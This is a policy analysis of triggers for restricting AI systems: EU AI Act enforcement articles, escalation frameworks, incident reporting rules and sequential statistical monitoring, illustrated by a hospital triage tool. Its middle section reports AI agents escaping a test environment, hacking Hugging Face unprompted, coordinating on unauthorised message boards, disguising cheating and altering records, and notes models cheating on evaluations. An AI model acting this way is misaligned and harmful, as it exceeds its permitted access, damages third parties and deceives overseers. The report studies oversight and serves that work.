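A provider can sometimes avoid the rules for high-risk systems by declaring that its system is not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority that doubts such a declaration can examine the system and reclassify it as high-risk. The provider must then meet the rules by a date the authority sets. It faces fines if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. If it still does not take adequate action, the authority can impose the restrictions in Article 79.

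A system can comply with every rule and still be dangerous. For instance, the triage tool might pass every required test but miss a rare kind of stroke that nobody thought to test for. The European Commission's *Article 82* allows an authority to require corrective measures for such a high-risk system. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified, even if no other country has objected. This additional review is reasonable because the company has broken no rule and could not have known what the authority would demand.

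Under Article 20, the provider must also act if it has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and it must tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authority. This is separate from its duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. The Article 20 duty can take effect much faster than the national procedure, but it depends on the provider being willing to conclude that its own product is at fault.

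### Proceedings by the AI Office

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, created a more complete procedure. It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of providers whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models, typically companies that offer a chatbot based on their own model. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. The AI Office also supervises providers of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

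The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must then notify the company. It can order the company to give access to the system and keep relevant data, and can impose repeated penalties until the company obeys. Before concluding that there was a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it may require. Before it restricts a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority.

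An investigation can end in a finding of breach or in a decision that closes the case. The company can also offer commitments, such as a new safeguard, which the AI Office can make legally binding. The AI Office can reopen a case settled this way if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information. It must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the names of the parties.

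These rules answer five of the six questions. They are weak on time limits, because the AI Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation. If a national authority requests action, however, the AI Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers.

### What applies now

The July 2026 amendments also postponed much of the Act, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026. The chapter containing Articles 79 to 93 has no later date of its own.

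| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alerts and the powers that follow, Articles 90 to 93 | In application |
| National restrictions on risky systems, Article 79 | In application, but authorities cannot yet enforce the high-risk requirements |
| Reclassification, Article 80, and compliant but risky systems, Article 82 | In application, but they depend on the rules that define high-risk systems, which do not apply yet |
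| Provider's corrective duty, Article 20 | Waits until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I |

The delay limits what Article 79 can achieve, because an authority checks a system against the Act's requirements, and those for high-risk systems are among the postponed parts. Under the Act's preamble (Springlex, 2024), the procedure should also cover prohibited systems and risky systems that breach the transparency rules. For now, an authority can use it most easily in these cases. Two further prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

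Many older systems will stay outside the postponed rules even after 2027. The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company could therefore sell its triage tool to private hospitals in late 2027, leave the design alone, and never come under Article 20 for that tool. This rewards companies for putting off improvements that would count as significant changes.

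### Reclassification in one direction

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, has written a framework for agencies that use AI in criminal justice, with different requirements for each level of risk. The council's *Appendix H* calls for substantial-risk systems to be reassessed every year, and immediately after certain events, such as evidence of systematic errors or use on a new population.

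If the assessment moves a system to a higher level, all the requirements of that level apply at once. If it places the system in the prohibited class, the agency must stop using it immediately. The protocol states these consequences clearly, but it describes no move to a lower level. Suppose a police department's software moves up because it makes more errors for one group than for others, and the vendor then fixes the fault. The protocol gives the department no procedure for recognising the repair, so the vendor has less reason to make it.

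### A score that sets the state

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, objects that monitoring often ends with a dashboard or a report, and that nobody has decided what should follow. Alsayed's framework tries to connect measurements to decisions. It has five "governance escalation states", called Monitored, Flagged, Restricted, Escalated and Critical, and a Deployment Assurance Score (DAS) that expresses how much confidence the evidence supports:

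DAS = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

FDI measures how much different fairness metrics disagree about the system. ΔFPR is the gap in false positive rate between demographic groups, and ΔFNR is the gap in false negative rate. TSZ measures how quickly FDI changes when an operator adjusts the decision threshold, the level of confidence at which the system outputs "yes". The four weights, α to δ, add up to 1.

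Alsayed applies the score to three versions of a facial recognition system: the original, one trained on batches balanced between groups, and one trained with focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight. The table compares the published scores with those that equal weights would produce.

| Version | FDI | ΔFPR | ΔFNR | TSZ | Published score | Score with equal weights | Published status |
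|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.304 | 0.694 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Escalated Governance |
| Balanced batches | 0.41 | 0.206 | 0.424 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 0.62 | 0.304 | 0.701 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Reassessment Required |

Alsayed chose the weights by judgement and leaves tests of other weights to future work. No single set of non-negative weights can produce the published scores, because any set that gives the original system 0.48 gives the balanced version at most 0.68, not the published 0.71. Either the weights changed between versions or some of the figures are wrong. Either way, a company contesting its status could not recalculate the score behind it.

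The TSZ term causes a different problem. Its slope has no upper limit and changes with the scale used to record the threshold, which should not affect a system's status. Suppose FDI rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The slope is 2, so the last bracket in the formula becomes −1. If both gaps between groups are 0.1, the system scores 0.40 with equal weights. If the operator records the same thresholds as 50 and 60 on a scale of 100, the slope falls to 0.02 and the score rises to about 0.90.

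The focal loss version also shows that the status can improve while the system gets worse. Accuracy fell from 78% to 75%, the average false negative rate rose from 43% to 51%, and neither gap between groups narrowed. The status moved from Escalated Governance to the milder Reassessment Required. The only inputs that improved were FDI and TSZ, which both concern disagreement between fairness metrics. Metrics can agree because a system is unfair by all of them, so less disagreement is weak evidence that a system has become safer.

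Even a reliable score would not determine a system's escalation state. Alsayed says the state depends on FDI, the two gaps, TSZ and the effectiveness of any repairs, but doesn't specify how to combine them or where the cutoffs are. The framework also has four overlapping lists of states: five escalation states, four escalation levels from Low to Critical, a table of five readiness classes, and a differently worded list of six readiness classes in the text. The table of responses uses the four levels, so a supervisor who marks a system as Flagged cannot look up what should happen next.

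The missing function is less serious because Alsayed intends the framework to support human judgement. But if people are to decide, the framework should specify who they are, whom they must inform and when their decisions expire, and it does not. Its most useful result comes from the facial recognition analysis, where raising the decision threshold moves the readiness class from Blocked Deployment (below 0.35) to Deployable (above 0.78). A system's status should therefore record the settings to which it applies, since an operator can make the status obsolete by changing the threshold.

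### Permission that can expire

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, the January 2026 proposal for revocable certificates, defines a system's state by its permission to operate. A certificate would cover one deployment of a system for a stated purpose, such as the triage tool in one hospital's emergency department. It would record any conditions, the version of the rules that applied, an expiry date and whether it had been revoked. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate, and a public log would record revocations.

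The expiry date is the best feature of this design. Under *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a system loses its permission unless someone renews it, whereas Article 79 lets it stay on the market unless an authority acts. Expiry therefore gives a company that wants to continue a reason to produce up-to-date evidence. However, a safe system could also lose its permission because the certifying body has a backlog.

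The proposal scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. In high-risk uses, every score must reach a minimum. This avoids a weakness of Alsayed's weighted sum, in which good results can offset a very bad one. With equal weights, a system with a false negative gap of 0.9 and perfect results on every other measure would get a DAS of about 0.78, higher than any of Alsayed's three versions received.

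However, the decision rule does not work as written. The proposal defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on third parties, yet requires both scores to exceed a minimum. A system could therefore fail because its risk or its effects on third parties were too small. Reversing these two scales would solve the problem.

The formula also compares the lowest of the five scores with the whole set of minimums, whereas the text compares each score with its own minimum. Suppose the minimums are 90 for control and 60 for auditability, and a system scores 95 and 70. According to the text, it passes both tests. But if the formula requires the lowest score to meet every minimum, the system fails, because its lowest score, 70, is below 90.

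The proposal also does not make clear who would control the status. In one passage, authorisation ends automatically when a score falls too low. In another, insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators can each terminate it. An insurer worried about a large claim could then shut down a hospital's triage tool overnight, even if patients would be in more danger without it. The proposal describes no way to appeal a revocation or restore a revoked certificate.

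### A table of states

The table below is a synthesis, and no law or proposal sets out these states in this form. It takes the idea of a short deadline from the panel's alerts and the idea of expiry from *AI Deployment Authorisation*, and it adds the interim state that Article 79 lacks. In every state, the record should name the system version and settings it covers. A supervisor should also be able to reopen a closed case on the same grounds as the AI Office, such as misleading information from the company.

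| State | Who may set it, and on what ground | Duties | Who must hear about it | If nobody acts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | The deployer or authority, when it accepts the system for a stated use | Provider and deployer collect the agreed data | Staff who use the system | Permission expires on a set date | Renewal, a flag or the end of use |
| Flagged | Any designated supervisor, with reason to suspect a problem | A named reviewer investigates, and the provider preserves relevant data | Provider and deployer | The flag stays, and the case passes to a more senior reviewer at the deadline | The reviewer closes it or changes the state, with reasons |
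| Under an interim measure | A supervisor with power to restrict use, when the possible harm is too grave to wait for the review | The deployer applies a temporary limit, and the reviewer gives the case priority | Provider, deployer and affected staff | The measure lapses on an early date unless the supervisor renews it with reasons | The review ends, or the supervisor lifts the measure |
| Restricted | The deployer for its own site, or the authority for a whole market, after finding that some uses are unsafe or unlawful | The deployer stays within the limits, and the provider corrects the fault | Other deployers and the authorities in their countries | The limits stay, and a new review falls due on a set date | Evidence of a successful repair, or a move to suspension |
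| Suspended | The deployer or authority, after finding that no use is acceptable for now | The deployer switches to its manual procedure, and the provider investigates | All deployers and the authorities in their countries | The suspension stays, and a set date forces a choice between restoration and withdrawal | Restoration, perhaps with limits, or withdrawal |
| Withdrawn | The provider or authority, after finding that the provider cannot or will not correct the fault | The provider ends access or removes the system, and preserves the records | All deployers and the public | The withdrawal stays | Only a new release with a new assessment |

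## Incident reports as triggers

A single death can be enough to flag the triage tool, but the people who know about it may be unable to act on it or may prefer to keep quiet. A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority about certain events within a set time.

A law that requires companies to report incidents has to specify which events count, how closely the system must be linked to the harm, how long the company has to report, who receives the report, and what the recipient must do with it. If the law leaves any of these out, companies may not report incidents, or their reports may not lead to any action.

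### From a death to a report

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is partly to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. An incident is serious if it leads to one of four outcomes, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) lists:

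- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a woman having a stroke tells the nurse only that she feels dizzy. The tool puts her in the non-urgent queue, the nurse does not overrule it, and the woman dies the next day. The definition probably covers her death, even if the company argues that the nurse made the decision, because it includes harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". The draft guidance gives a very similar example, in which a wrong medical analysis does harm only after a clinician relies on it.

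The hospital will usually learn of the death first, and Article 26 of the Act requires it to tell the company immediately. The company must report as soon as it suspects that the tool caused the death, and no later than 10 days after it becomes aware of the incident. For most other incidents the limit is 15 days, but the company must report sooner if it finds that a causal link is reasonably likely. Finding the cause may take months, so the company can send an incomplete report by the deadline and complete it later.

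After reporting the incident, the company has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before altering the tool in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This protects the evidence without making the company wait for permission.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Within seven days, the authority must take "appropriate measures", which can include a recall or a ban. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. Seven days is too short to establish the cause of most failures, so the authority will often have to decide from an incomplete report. Article 73 does not require anyone to warn other hospitals that use the tool.

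Two limits narrow the duty to report. If the triage tool is legally a medical device, the company reports the death under the rules for medical devices, and the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft guidance also counts such breaches only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. This second limit works against early warning, because a tool that discriminates in forty hospitals will first come to notice through single cases, none of which would require a report.

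### Four sets of rules

The duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not yet bind companies in practice. The Act's *Article 113* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems, but not Article 73 itself, so for now there are no systems for it to apply to. The duty starts on the same two dates as the other postponed rules for high-risk systems, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

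The guidance is not final either. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September 2025, and it took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. The Commission could therefore still change how it interprets indirect harm or large-scale breaches.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and this duty already applies. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers of the most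 advanced models. The table gives the New York deadline and starting date as reported when the governor signed the law in December 2025.

| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Recipient's duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The four serious outcomes above | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authority | Take appropriate measures within 7 days and notify the Commission | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
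| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed deadline for a response | Article 55 since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Three kinds of incident with actual harm, and one kind of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in the 24-hour cases | Publish a summary report, starting in 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
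| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State of New York | No fixed deadline for a response | 1 January 2027 |

The state laws require much less than the European rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, and that a report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed some of the incident categories in California's SB 53 to incidents that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

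California also exempts the reports from public records requests and lets companies have trade secrets removed, although the state legislature and governor can receive the reports, according to CalMatters (2025). This may make companies more candid, but a rival developer whose system has the same weakness may learn nothing from a report until the state publishes its summary.

### The Hugging Face incident

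In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities.

California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the incident to them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and the incident injured nobody. The fourth requires no injury, but it has three conditions:

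- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena examined these conditions in July. The first was uncertain because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the second was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The third looked hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited.

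Evidence on that question came in late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had tried to disguise their cheating and had altered some records. But the investigators also reported that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, so the evidence does not settle whether the condition was met. State officials had given their answer more than two weeks earlier. Arnold and Llerena object to rules that require someone to judge an incident before a report has supplied the facts needed to judge it. SB 53 works this way, because no report is due until someone has made that judgement.

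The European threshold is easier to meet because Article 55 does not make reporting conditional on deception. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches also fits an intrusion into another company's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

It is less clear that the Act covered the models involved. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not extend to real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.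 The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its involvement gives a firmer basis for a duty to report. The same attack by unreleased models alone might fall outside the Act.

An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The office followed up by asking both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

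In later incidents, much still depended on the company's own reading of the rules. OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a German wiki in May, an incident Reuters brought to light. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm in the wiki case, and TNW points out that no deadline clearly covers harmless misbehaviour. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

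### What the investigation left open

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

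The agreement with OpenAI limited *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) to the three subjects in its title. In it, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood says the investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI investigated the breach, or whether the planned remedies were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. But OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the breach of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

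The investigation therefore could not establish what OpenAI knew in May, or whether acting on that knowledge would have protected Hugging Face. A supervisor deciding whether to restrict OpenAI's use of such agents would need those answers more than the number of agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation, and OpenAI does not set its scope.

It is also unclear why the models behaved this way. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access investigators would need. They would have to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, they would also want to see how a model's behaviour changes when the developer removes parts of that data.

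### Seven proposals

Kara (2026), in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the incident to argue for seven changes:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
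4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second proposal would remove the doubt about unreleased models. The fourth and fifth address practical problems in the July incident. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only five days later. Agents had also altered some of the records they could reach, so investigators depended on copies that the agents could not edit. The third proposal would do the most to change what happens after a report, provided that someone other than the company sets the scope of the investigation.

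Near misses are worth reporting because they reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and included near misses in their definition of an incident. An obvious objection is that including them would give authorities too many reports.

Suppose 50 hospitals use the triage tool and each sees 10,000 urgent patients a year. The tool misses 2% of them, or 200 per hospital, and nurses catch half of those mistakes in time. If each mistake they catch counts as a near miss, the authority will receive 5,000 reports a year about one product. If reviewing each report takes two hours, the work would occupy about six full-time reviewers, who would learn only that the tool works as well as the hospitals expected.

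Advanced models raise the same problem. METR has found that they routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt would produce so many reports that the important cases would be hard to find.

The authority would learn as much about the triage tool from an annual count as from the 5,000 separate reports. A separate report is worth the effort when the event is unexpected, for instance if the tool stopped using blood pressure after an update. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose that companies report what is most likely to change the understanding of a risk, such as a failed safeguard or a surprising ability. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send only a brief notice while still containing an incident. Under a test based on surprise, the company would judge what is surprising, so the authority would need the power to check the company's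 internal records.

Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. An early report gives an authority evidence for a penalty and may give victims evidence for a lawsuit. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop anyone from using the facts in it. A safe harbour could protect companies more. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

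A narrow safe harbour would stop the authority from using the report itself to prove fault, but the authority could still investigate by other means, and victims would keep their right to compensation. If the safe harbour were broad, reporting an incident would excuse the company from paying for it, which would weaken the incentive liability gives companies to prevent harm. A narrow safe harbour, available only for prompt and complete reports, is therefore the safer design. Kara's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because it is unclear how much of the companies' silence comes from fear of legal action and how much from concern for their reputation.

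A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can carry out fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena would prevent this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

### Data that authorities do not see

Even a perfect report describes only one event, so to judge how serious the event is, an authority also needs to know how widely people use the system and what happens when it does not fail. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024, Ada Lovelace Institute) describes who holds this information. The table combines its account with the reporting rules above.

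| Information | Who holds it | What authorities usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Which products use a model, and in which sectors and countries | Model developers and cloud companies | Surveys and estimates of online activity |
| How people use a product, including conversations, flagged misuse and agents' activity logs | The companies that run the product | What companies volunteer or an authority specifically requests |
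| Harm and near misses | Organisations that use the product, and the people affected | Events above a reporting threshold |
| Wider effects, such as changes in employment or trust in news | Nobody holds a full record | Scattered research |
| A developer's internal use of its own models | The developer | In California, confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |

The first row matters because an authority cannot calculate rates of harm from incident reports alone. Suppose it receives ten reports of deaths for each of two triage tools. If hospitals used one tool on 50,000 patients and the other on 5 million, the first has a reported death rate 100 times as high. Stein and Dunlop point out that competition authorities can sometimes request data on which companies use a model, mostly when examining mergers. The AI Office can now demand information about general-purpose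 models, but it has to know what to ask for.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some of the data in the second row. A government that could read people's conversations with chatbots could use them against its critics. Stein and Dunlop mention that monitoring could cover only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Authorities could also receive totals without any personal details. Britain's Office for National Statistics already does this with anonymised payment data from credit card companies.

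People harmed by a system may have information that no company has. SB 53 requires California to set up a way for the public to report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But people can report an AI incident only if they know an AI system was involved. A stroke patient who waits four hours sees a nurse and a full waiting room, so she will probably complain about the nurse unless the hospital tells her about the triage tool.

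## Statistical triggers

Incident reports work for harm that someone notices. If the triage tool's miss rate rises from 2% to 4%, each missed patient looks like the ones the hospital already expected, so staff can detect the change only by counting. A statistical trigger specifies in advance which count, or calculation based on counts, will flag the tool.

The examples below assume that doctors review enough records each week to find out how the tool handled 100 patients who needed urgent care. These 100 cases have to be a fair sample, including patients the tool sent to the wrong queue.

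### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

At a miss rate of 2%, a hospital with 100 cases a week should expect two misses a week on average, but chance will sometimes produce more. Even if nothing has changed, about 5% of weeks will have five or more misses. A hospital that flags the tool whenever this happens has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a common standard in statistics.

That rate applies to a single test. The chance that 52 independent weekly tests produce no false alarms is 0.95^52, or about 7%, so the hospital has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that a classical test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A monitor instead tests repeatedly and stops when a result seems significant.

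Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms in streams of scores that an AI judge gave to chatbot answers and summaries. A standard test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. Li calls this test the industry default.

The hospital could make each weekly test stricter, for example by dividing the 5% among 52 tests. This would work for one year, but the hospital would have to decide in advance how long to monitor the tool.

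### Control charts and fixed ranges

A control chart plots each week's count against limits, usually set three standard deviations from the expected value. For the triage tool, the expected count is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the chart flags the tool at seven misses. This reduces the chance of a false alarm to 0.4% a week, or about 19% a year.

If the miss rate doubles to 4%, each week has only an 11% chance of reaching the seven-miss threshold, so the hospital waits more than nine weeks on average for a flag. The chart also uses each week's count separately, so three consecutive weeks with six misses would not trigger a flag.

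AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, gives example ranges in a non-binding guide to post-market monitoring. It suggests an automatic alert when an indicator leaves its range:

| Indicator | Example of an acceptable range |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 0–10% |
| Accuracy | 85–100% |
| Recall, the share of true cases that the system finds | 80–100% |

Providers are supposed to adapt these ranges to their own risks. For the triage tool, a recall of 80% would mean missing 20% of urgent patients, ten times the rate the hospital accepted. Two of the ranges also conflict, because a system with 88% accuracy passes on accuracy but fails on its 12% error rate. The ranges don't specify a sample size either, although a recall of 80% is unreliable if it is based on only five patients.

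The guide notes that a fixed minimum can hide a decline. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, a minimum of 98% raises no alert. AESIA therefore recommends keeping a history of results so that supervisors can see the trend.

### Adding up the evidence

The sequential likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, turns such a history into a single number. The hospital compares the possibility that the miss rate is still 2% with the possibility that it has risen to 4%. After each case, the hospital divides the probability of the result at a 4% miss rate by its probability at 2%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.

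- A miss is twice as likely at 4%, so it adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693.
- A correct result is slightly less likely at 4%, so it subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) is −0.0206.

About 34 correct results cancel one miss. On average, the total falls by about 0.0063 per case if the true miss rate is 2% and rises by about 0.0079 per case if it is 4%.

Suppose the hospital flags the tool when the total reaches 4.605, the natural logarithm of 100. The results are then 100 times as likely at a rate of 4% as at 2%. If the rate is 4% from the start, the total reaches this threshold after roughly 580 cases (4.605/0.0079). The true average is about 30 cases higher, because the last miss usually pushes the total past the threshold. At 100 cases a week, the hospital waits about six weeks, compared with more than nine for the control chart.

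Wald's test also has a lower line, at which it stops and accepts the 2% rate. A monitor has no lower line because a tool that works today may fail next year. However, a similar calculation can help a hospital decide whether to lift a restriction.

### Why the test allows constant checking

The same calculation describes a bet. The hospital starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Each miss doubles the money, and each correct result multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true miss rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

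0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and at any rate below 2% it loses money on average.

Suppose many hospitals make these bets on tools that all have a true rate of 2%, and each stops if its money reaches 100. If more than 1% of them ever reached 100, the average holding would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance that a sound tool ever triggers a flag is therefore at most 1%, however long or often the hospital checks it. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality.

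Statisticians call a running value with this property an e-process. In Li's experiments, an e-process with a false-alarm limit of 10% raised a false alarm on 3% of the unchanged streams.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A hospital that never placed a bet would hold 1 unit forever, so it would meet the guarantee but never flag a dangerous tool. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly warns that a valid e-process can have no power to detect anything. A supervisor who sees "valid at any time" in a product description should also ask how fast the monitor detects a given decline.

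### False alarms against delay

The table shows the average number of cases before a flag, ignoring the small overshoot at the end.

| Rate tested against 2% | Money needed for a flag | Limit on lifetime false alarms | True rate | Average cases before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 5% | 4% | 380 |
| 4% | 100 | 1% | 4% | 580 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 870 |
| 4% | 100 | 1% | 3% | 5,800 |
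| 3% | 100 | 1% | 3% | 2,080 |
| 3% | 100 | 1% | 4% | 720 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% requires only 290 more cases when a test is designed to detect a doubling of the monitored rate from 2% to 4%. Smaller increases take many more cases to detect, and a test designed to detect a rise to 3% needs about three and a half times as many as one designed to detect a rise to 4%.

Choosing the wrong alternative rate can be worse than choosing a strict threshold. The test of 2% against 4% accumulates evidence for the higher rate, on average, only when the true rate is above about 2.9%. Below that, the evidence from correct results outweighs the evidence from misses, and the hospital may never see a flag even though its tool has become worse.

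Nobody knows in advance how bad a decline will be, so the hospital can bet half its money on a rate of 3% and half on 4%. The combined bet is still fair. It needs at most about 670 cases to detect a rate of 4% and about 2,390 to detect 3%. Splitting the bet is usually worth the small loss of speed.

Delay in flagging a worse tool harms patients. In the earlier example, a hospital saw 10,000 urgent patients a year, or about 192 a week. During the six weeks before a flag, a tool with a 4% miss rate would miss about 22 more of these patients than one with a 2% rate. If doctors reviewed all 192 cases each week instead of 100, the flag would come after about three weeks. Reviewing more cases each week can therefore shorten the delay without raising the number of false alarms.

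### The cumulative sum

Wald's running total is slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good performance. After a year of good results, or 5,200 cases, the total has fallen to about −33. If the miss rate then doubles, the total has to climb back from there, and the hospital waits about 4,700 cases, or 11 months, for an alarm.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. If S is the total and x is the latest score (0.693 or −0.0206), the rule is:

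new S = max(0, old S + x)

With the same threshold of 4.605, a CUSUM that is at zero when the rate doubles flags the tool after a little under 500 cases on average, even if the tool had worked well for years before that.

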